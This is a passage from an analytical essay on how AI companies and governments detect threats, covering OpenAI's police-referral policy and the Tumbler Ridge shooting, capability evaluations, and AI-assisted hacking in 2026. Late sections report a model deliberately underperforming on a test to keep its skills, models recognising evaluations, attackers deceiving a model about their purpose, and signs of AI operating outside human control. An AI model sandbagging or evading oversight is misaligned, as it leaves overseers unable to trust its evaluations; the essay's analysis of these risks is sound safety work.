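In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) added that the company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026 the wording was firmer, stating that OpenAI "notifies" the police of imminent and credible risks, and a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

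Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a similar system in an August 2025 post on its safeguards. The company uses classifiers, bans accounts, and has a threat-intelligence team that compares unusual account activity with outside reports and watches forums where criminals gather. Its privacy policy at the time allowed it to disclose user data to protect people's safety, but did not specify how imminent or credible a threat had to be.

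Google's general policy on government requests allows the company to give an agency information in an emergency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy lists bomb threats and school shootings as examples. Google also has people read some conversations with its chatbot, Gemini, to improve the product. It disconnects those conversations from users' accounts, which protects privacy but makes these reviews a poor way to find an attacker.

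OpenAI's rule is the most specific of the three, and the only one from which users can tell roughly when the company will report a conversation to the police. But it depends on the words "imminent" and "credible", which two reviewers can interpret very differently, as Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge. Employees reviewed the account and banned it. They also considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but did not. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

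About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI said it limited alerts to imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and a brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police too.

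OpenAI has admitted all of this except the staff debate, which it has not publicly described in detail. The lawsuits make further allegations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia sued in a federal court in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in its filing. No court has tested these allegations.

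Victims' families had already filed seven lawsuits in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including students and teachers, joined them in September, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). They want damages and OpenAI's internal documents about the decision. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). That argument does not address who recommended what.

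The attacker's conversations with ChatGPT are the biggest gap in the public evidence. The province asked OpenAI for them, and OpenAI refused. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as exchanges between the attacker and the chatbot, but it did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). Unless a court or OpenAI confirms the exchanges, the claim that ChatGPT coached the attacker is unproven. The claim that a call to the police would have stopped her is also unproven.

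In a letter dated 26 February 2026, 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today, because its criteria have become more flexible. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked on those criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in use before February, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old rule to see which now qualified for referral.

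### What attackers tell other people

Psychologists have studied for decades how attackers behave before they attack. A main finding concerns leakage, which J. Reid Meloy and Mary Ellen O'Toole defined in 2011 as telling a third party of an intent to harm a target. Leakage differs from a threat, which is made to the target. The United States Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 American school attacks for a 2002 report. In 81 percent of cases, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. Only 17 percent of the attackers had threatened their targets directly.

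Adults leak their intent less often than minors do. In a 2018 study of 63 American active shooters, the FBI researchers James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun found that 88 percent of those under 18 had leaked their intent, but only 51 percent of the adults had. Paul Gill and colleagues found in 2014 that 64 percent of 119 lone-actor terrorists had told family or friends. In a 2021 study of 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States, Jillian Peterson and colleagues found that 46 percent had leaked their intent. A service that waited for leakage would miss many attackers, perhaps half of the adults.

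These studies started with people who had attacked, so they do not show how often harmless people say similar things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 56 percent of attackers leak and 1 percent of harmless people say something that looks the same. The likelihood ratio is 56, higher than in the code-burning example. But if 1 person in a million is planning an attack, the sign raises the chance that a particular person is planning one to about 1 in 18,000.

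Research on school threats gives some idea of how often people act on such talk. In 2004 Dewey Cornell and colleagues reported on 188 student threats that trained teams in Virginia schools assessed. The teams resolved 70 percent of them quickly as jokes, outbursts or other passing remarks, and principals later reported that few students had carried out their threats. Some students may have stopped because the school stepped in, so the figures do not show how many would have carried out their threats if adults had ignored them.

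Talk is more informative when combined with other behavior. In 2012 Meloy and colleagues proposed eight warning behaviors: leakage, direct threats, planning or preparing an attack, a growing fixation on a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers, a first act of violence that seems to be a test, a burst of activity around the target, and signs that the person sees no alternative to violence. They then compared nine German school shooters with 17 students who had worried their schools but did not intend an attack. Five of the behaviors were significantly more common among the shooters, including preparation, fixation and identification with earlier attackers, but not leakage. The study is small, with only 26 people, but the finding about leakage makes sense because alarming talk had often brought the harmless students to the school's attention.

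An AI company's filters select users for alarming talk, so a reviewer learns little from finding more of it in the flagged accounts. The reviewer would learn more from a change over several weeks, such as a user moving from anger at a school to questions about its timetable. Chat logs can show fixation and identification quite well, and sometimes planning, but they are much worse at showing a first act of violence or a sudden round of errands.

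Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent can see the teenager's life offline, and an alert does less harm than a police visit if the suspicion is wrong.

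It is unclear how well findings about leakage apply to chatbots. Meloy and O'Toole counted diaries and letters as leakage, as well as conversations, so a chat log might qualify. But a teenager who tells a friend about a plan may want attention or want to be stopped, while a person typing to a chatbot may think nobody will read what they write. Users might therefore be more candid with a chatbot, which would make a violent statement a stronger warning sign. They might also try out violent ideas that they would never mention to a friend, which would make it a weaker one.

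### Was the decision of June 2025 wrong?

It is fairer to judge the response to the flagged account by what a sensible reviewer should have done in June 2025 with every account that looked like it, because knowing what happened in Tumbler Ridge makes this one look like an obvious warning. OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts there were.

The number of similar accounts could settle whether to refer them. Suppose that exactly one belonged to a future attacker who would kill eight people, and that a referral had a 1 in 5 chance of stopping the attack. Referring all of the accounts would then save 1.6 lives on average. With 1,000 accounts, 999 referrals would be needless, so the policy is worthwhile if each needless referral does less than about 1/620 as much harm as a death. With 100,000 accounts, the limit falls to about 1/62,500. The US Department of Transportation values preventing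 one death at roughly $13 million, so the two limits are equivalent to about $21,000 and $210 of harm per needless referral.

A police visit probably does less than $21,000 worth of harm to most innocent people, though a few visits end in an arrest, a lost job or a shooting. But a visit could easily do more than $210 worth. So referring the account was probably right if there were a thousand accounts like it, and doubtful if there were a hundred thousand. Counting the 27 people injured would favor referral somewhat more.

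The staff debate might narrow the range. The reviewers' recommendation to call the police was strong evidence if they made such recommendations only a few times a year, and the company's leaders should then have needed a good reason to overrule it. It was much weaker evidence if they made them every day. The internal documents that the plaintiffs want could show how often they did.

The case against the rule is stronger than the case against the people who applied it. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI was probably right that no attack was imminent. But imminence was the wrong test, because it depends on timing, which Grabo thought analysts were least likely to get right. In the FBI study, 77 percent of the active shooters had spent at least a week planning, which leaves time to act on evidence that doesn't show when an attack will happen. A rule based on whether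 the user seemed to be moving toward violence would have suited the evidence better. It would also have produced more false alarms, as OpenAI's looser criteria presumably do.

The imminence test comes from American law. Communications companies may give the contents of messages to the authorities without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A company that adopted this test for its own referrals was using an established legal standard, though one that suits a kidnapping better than a slowly developing plan.

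The 1 in 5 chance of success is also a guess. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI that a young man in Florida had guns and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office, and about six weeks later he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. In Tumbler Ridge the police already knew of the attacker's mental-health history. A referral might have prompted them to look again, or they might have filed it without acting.

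### When users hide their purpose

Van Rootselaar's conversations alarmed people who read them, but a professional attacker will try to avoid typing anything alarming. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run a cyber espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

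The operators lied about who they were and why they wanted help. An honest security tester would have described the work the same way, so their stated purpose was useless as evidence. The pattern of activity was harder to disguise. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human could have done by hand. Legitimate testing firms also automate their work, so speed alone was a weak sign of an attack. Combined with the choice of targets, it was much stronger evidence, because few testers have permission to break into dozens of unrelated companies and foreign governments.

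Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent, while banning accounts as it found them, notifying the affected organizations and contacting the authorities. Some outside security researchers complained that the report had too little technical detail for them to check its claims or look for the same intruders on their own networks. The detection was a success, but it gave only tactical warning, and some victims had already lost data by the time Anthropic detected the activity.

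The method works for hacking because the attack runs through the company's computers. The operators could disguise their purpose, but they had to send the requests to run the campaign. A shooter does not need a chatbot, so the company may see some of the shooter's thinking but none of the preparation. For the same reason, closing the accounts interrupted the espionage at least for a while, but banning Van Rootselaar did not prevent the shooting.

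Activity outside the chat can also expose a group. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts operating from Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with AI-written social media posts and found a self-described Israeli institute, a website full of copied academic work and a country ranking that favored Russia. Propaganda has to be public to work, so investigators could follow it beyond ChatGPT. People who plan violence alone rarely leave such a trail. AI-assisted hackers, whose attacks rose sharply in the fall of 2026, can avoid company monitoring by running downloadable models.

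### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also did not disclose which countries were involved, how many people the police arrested or how many conversations its staff had reviewed.

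Two hundred referrals in three months is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million, that would be one referral for every 2.5 million users. In the hypothetical example of a billion users, about 10,000 people were still under suspicion after human review, so either OpenAI's reviewers dismiss far more cases than the reviewers in that example, or its criteria for referral are still strict. Judging whether they are too strict would require knowing how many of the 200 people were really preparing an attack, and how many of the users OpenAI banned without a referral later hurt someone.

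OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of discussing, over two months of conversations, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A court released the farmer on 13 August after 54 days in custody and ordered him to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

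His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without the chatbot's replies. If so, that is a serious weakness in the evidence, because the replies could show whether he and the chatbot were writing a story or whether the chatbot had brought up the subject. The dates also imply an arrest around 20 June, so the case cannot come from the third-quarter referrals it was supposed to illustrate. The intervention may still have saved a child's life, but outsiders cannot tell, and the people involved may not know either.

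OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. Unlike referrals, which the company initiates, these requests came from the authorities. The same page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI makes these reports at hundreds of times the rate of violence referrals, partly because the law requires them and partly because possessing the material is usually a crime in itself, so the company rarely has to guess what the user intends.

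OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful additions would be the number of accounts that reviewers considered but did not refer, and what the police found when they followed up on referrals.

### Should the law require companies to report?

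American federal law lets a company report a planned attack but generally does not require it to. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it does not require companies to tell the police about violence toward others. Incident-reporting laws for AI developers mostly cover failures of the systems themselves. The European Union does require online hosting services to promptly inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. How far this duty extends to private chatbot conversations depends partly on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

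Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). If Parliament passes it, setting up the new regulator will take about 18 months. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general wanted the law quickly but thought it fell short of what the province had asked for. Much will depend on whether crisis protocols must include calling the police, and on what evidence would require a call.

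The main objection to any such duty is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and many, including those with nothing to hide, would stop if they expected a stranger to read the conversation and perhaps call the police. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which are legal to read, dropped markedly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. Someone frightened by his own violent fantasies might be safer talking about them, even to a chatbot, than keeping quiet.

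One reply is that therapists keep confidences and still report dangerous patients. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. California's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, and many other states adopted similar rules.

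Duty-to-warn laws, which require therapists to act when a patient threatens violence, may have done harm. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in 2014 and estimated that mandatory versions of these laws raised homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous ones. The figure is uncertain because states that adopted the laws may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence. A therapist also knows the patient and can ask another question before warning anyone, whereas an AI company's reviewer is reading a stranger's words.

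Companies already scan conversations for many kinds of abuse, so a policy of referring some users to the authorities adds little intrusion for the great majority, who will never be referred. For a person whom the authorities visit as a result, the referral causes nearly all of the harm. Scanning that a company chooses to do also differs from scanning that the government requires. American law requires companies to report child abuse images that they find but does not require them to search for any, partly because courts might treat a compelled search as a government search that needs a warrant.

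Canada would face a similar constraint. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, explains that a law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The constitution also protects nearly all expression that conveys meaning, except threats of violence. A violent short story is protected, but it may be hard to distinguish from a threat using software.

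A narrow duty to report seems defensible. Companies would have to report a user when trained reviewers conclude that the user is probably preparing to hurt someone, whether or not the attack is imminent, and would have to include the chatbot's side of the conversation. The penalties need as much care as the threshold for reporting. If the law fines a company for missing an attacker but does not fine it for reporting an innocent person, its lawyers will want it to report nearly everything. Police already have this problem with child abuse reports. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and often could not tell which were urgent.

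## Do tests of AI capability give warning of attacks?

Reports about individual users can overwhelm the police, and a user who hides his purpose may never be reported. AI companies can also look for danger by testing the model instead of judging its users. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Companies usually run these tests before they release the model.

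### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Evaluators begin with a threat scenario. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree tries to make a known disease agent and gets stuck on the laboratory work. The evaluators then design a test of whether the model would get that person past the problem. The company decides in advance what result would be worrying, and ties this threshold to a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft of the model.

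Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Small groups of people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with ordinary internet access averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 percent. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold but could not rule it out, so it turned on the stronger safeguards.

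The leading companies describe the danger in similar terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices creating a known chemical or biological threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers attackers with low to medium resources. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to give the company time to prepare before a later model reaches that level.

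None of these thresholds requires evidence that somebody is planning an attack. This is capability-based warning, as in the older debate about armies, but applied to AI models instead of enemy divisions. The companies take the supply of willing attackers as given and assume that these people lack skill. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar assumption in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This assumption is reasonable for the next year or two, but over a longer period, easier attacks may tempt people who would otherwise never have considered one.

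The link between thresholds and safeguards has also loosened. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more capable model. Its 2026 policy drops that promise and relies more on published risk reports. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Crossing a threshold may therefore start an argument inside the company about what to do, much as an intelligence warning does inside a government.

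### A trial with 153 novices

A good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, working with the research group Active Site, reported a more realistic test called a human uplift trial, which measures how much AI raises people's performance. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt hands-on tasks that together modeled part of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models.

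The AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly harmful) to 2.62.

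The trial is better evidence than the graded plans, and it suggests that knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably not have detected a real doubling of the success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. A careful trial takes longer than the interval between model releases, which is a serious drawback in a warning system.

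Even a perfect trial would supply only one of the two numbers that matter:

expected successful attacks = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

As an invented example, suppose 200 people a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.02 a year. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, that rises to 0.028. If ten times as many people also try because AI makes an attack look feasible, it rises to 0.28, and nearly all of that increase comes from a change that the trial did not measure.

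### The attacks of fall 2026

Biological attacks are too rare to show whether capability tests give useful warning, but hacking is common. AI-assisted hacking rose sharply in the fall of 2026, after several years of official forecasts.

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, predicted that attackers would mostly improve old methods instead of inventing new ones, and would hit more systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably make hacking tools easier to build. The NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent on the British government's scale.

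The companies' own tests gave similar results. In spring 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in that category.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended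 target.

In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand) said in a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, that "the timeline is not years, it is months." That summer AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A gap of 4 to 7 months after Mythos in April means that anyone might be able to download a comparable model sometime between August and November.

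The attacks came roughly on that schedule, but apparently for a different reason. In July a developer published ARTEX, a free program meant for authorized security testing. It connects to whatever language model the user chooses and runs most of a break-in by itself. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a 13 November alert, describes misuse since at least August in ten sectors, including finance, energy and health care. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The attackers preferred cheap, fast models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

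On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), using "Super Intelligence" as the Trump administration's required term for AI. It reported campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. Neither agency gave a count of attacks, so part of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognizing them.

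| | Earlier forecasts | Reports from fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Old methods, used faster and more widely | Old weaknesses, exploited faster and more cheaply |
| Timing | By 2027; later, within months | Misuse from August, marked rise from September |
| Attackers | A wider range of states, criminals and novices | Criminals and states, mostly unnamed |
| Targets | Poorly defended systems and critical infrastructure | At least ten sectors, with few named victims |

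The agencies were right about the kind of attack, but hackers have always preferred known weaknesses, so a forecaster could have guessed this without test results. New Zealand's NCSC had instead stressed newly discovered flaws in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. The British forecast about automation looks less accurate, because the FBI describes ARTEX as needing little human involvement once the user has set a goal. However, that forecast was about advanced attacks and was hedged.

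The Five Eyes statement was well timed, since misuse of ARTEX began about two months later. Other forecasts were less helpful. On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials were then seeing many more vulnerabilities but no matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency said the rise in attacks had begun in September, about two months before Horne's warning. Another November announcement, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure "within two years". That forecast allowed for an attack the following week, but a hospital planning its budget would have thought it had longer.

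The forecasts about attackers and targets were too broad to be wrong. The FBI did not identify those responsible even after the attacks (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The most specific warning of the year came from watching attackers rather than from testing models. On 19 August, American agencies reported that unidentified hackers were scouting Siemens industrial controllers in the United States and preparing AI-written scripts to attack them (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

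The capability warnings were still useful because an organization could respond by installing security fixes without knowing who would attack or when. Installing fixes takes few resources and helps against every attacker. But the warnings didn't help anyone decide whom to investigate. The companies' thresholds also had little effect on these attacks, because a threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI triggers safeguards only on that company's models, and most of the attackers were using models from other developers.

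The tests may also have directed attention to the wrong change. Evaluators were measuring how good the best models had become, but the new development that summer was a free program that made ordinary models easy to use for hacking. In July British and American evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the frontier. That result might have falsely reassured defenders, because breaking into a neglected server does not require the best model. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work, which was probably more relevant to the fall attacks.

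### Alarms that critics call false

Other warnings based on AI capability have not yet been followed by a visible attack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that wrote passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

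The staged release of GPT-2 probably did not stop a disaster. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August 2019, and no wave of misuse followed. This weakens the defenders' argument that a quiet aftermath may mean the precaution worked, as with Israel's alert in the spring of 1973. Still, the nine-month delay did little harm, and the staged release may have been a sensible rehearsal for more capable models.

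The biological safeguards are harder to judge. OpenAI followed Anthropic in July 2025, treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Critics can point out that the Active Site trial, which used models of about that date, found little effect, and that no mass-casualty biological attack is publicly known to have relied on AI.

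A quiet year is very weak evidence that the companies are wrong, though. Suppose that, if they are right, unprotected models add a 2 percent chance of a major attack each year. A year without that attack is then 98 percent likely if they are right and certain if they are wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98. Ten quiet years lower the ratio to about 0.82. If the safeguards work perfectly, a quiet year is certain whether or not the companies are right, so it isn't evidence either way.

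For the same reason, the companies cannot treat the absence of attacks as evidence for their case, since that argument could be used to defend any alarm. They could make their case testable by saying in advance what result would lead them to remove a safeguard. Models without safeguards also offer a comparison. Open-weight models have probably reached the general level of Claude Opus 4 by now, although their skill in biology may differ. If so, the filters on closed models no longer prevent a determined novice from getting that level of help, and a continued absence of attacks would count slightly against the original alarm.

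The precaution could be right even if the alarm is probably false, because the potential harm is so large. The main drawback is that some legitimate biologists get refusals. A false alarm might also lead officials who remember GPT-2 to discount a better-founded warning later.

The newest case is Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had performed comparably in AISI's tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. That result weakens the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, and critics could take it as a sign that Anthropic had overstated its case, but a second model with similar abilities increases the danger. The fall attacks do not settle whether Anthropic overstated its case, because they relied mainly on weaker models and old flaws.

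Coincidence can also make an alarm seem justified. In mid-November, just as the FBI issued its ARTEX alert, Americans suffered a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of the outages to ARTEX.

### What a low score can hide

A model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could. In an experiment reported in December 2024, the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents implying that a high score would lead developers to remove their mathematical skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent.

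The experiment gave the model a motive to underperform, so it does not show how often models do this on their own. But a low score on a dangerous task may now reflect either weakness or concealment, so it is less reassuring. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks.

Once every strong model passes a test, the scores no longer show which is more capable. In April, AISI wrote that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy. By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

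AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. Such a large jump is a problem for anyone relying on an alert threshold. Google DeepMind's design relies on scores passing through a middle range in which the company can prepare, but scores on this test skipped that range.

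For open-weight models, safeguards triggered by a capability threshold mostly fail. A developer can test the model before release but can't control copies afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards. Testing closed models still gives defenders some notice, because open-weight models will probably match the best closed models' current capabilities within months. AISI puts this lag at 4 to 7 months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a slightly longer one. This lead time is perhaps the most useful warning that capability tests provide, and AISI's figures suggest it is shrinking.

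### Watching behavior instead

Some researchers therefore propose looking for outward signs of dangerous AI use. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 observable traces of an AI system operating outside human control. They rated each trace on how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. A human attacker using an AI tool is a different problem, but several of the traces could apply there too. The table gives four of their ratings, and its last column extends the idea to human attackers.

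| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Use against human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more thorough work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High | Good, because AI gives novices skills that do not fit their aims |
| Traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High | Partial, because attackers can run models themselves |
| Unexpected outside connections or copying across servers | Low, or high with regulatory access | High | Good, though ordinary break-ins look similar |
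| Nonstop activity at inhuman speed | Medium | Low | Good for spotting automation, poor for judging intent |

Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory because there were no confirmed incidents to check it against. The FBI's December notice is more firmly based on real intrusions. It lists signs of an automated attacker, including very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered passwords. The FBI treats speed as informative, while Bollinger and colleagues rate it low, because the FBI is looking for automated attackers and they are looking for machines that have escaped their operators. Speed is good evidence of automation but poor evidence of escape, since plenty of software runs all night under its operators' control.

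How strong a sign is also depends on who sees it. An AI company has trouble telling criminals from hired testers, as in the espionage campaign of 2025, and the FBI warns that attackers may label their traffic with words such as "authorized". A bank knows whether it hired someone to test its website, so the same probing is a soft indicator for the company but close to a hard one for the bank.

Behavioral signs become less reliable over time, however. The FBI advises organizations to check suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because an address that an attacker used last month may now belong to an innocent business. The NCSC observed that the current tools are easy to detect, but that future ones may be built for stealth. A sign that appears only once the attack has started gives tactical warning at best, and in the fastest ARTEX intrusions, defenders had less than three hours.

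Earlier signs would have to come from the companies that run the models, which could see an attacker preparing. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for these companies to share data with independent monitors. In the fall attacks, shared data might have let someone match a burst of requests at a model provider with a break-in at a bank. It would not have covered attackers who ran a downloaded model on their own machines. The NCSC also found that other attackers were buying access through illegal resellers, which can hide the real customer from the provider.

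## Could a state's secret AI crash program be detected in time?

A government that trains its own AI models does not need an account with an AI company, so data from model providers would not expose its crash program. Rivals would have to find the program through its chips, electricity, buildings or people, early enough to respond. Intelligence services have looked for secret nuclear and biological weapons programs since the 1940s. They have often found them late or badly misjudged their scale, and in Iraq they reported programs that did not exist.

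### What past estimates got wrong

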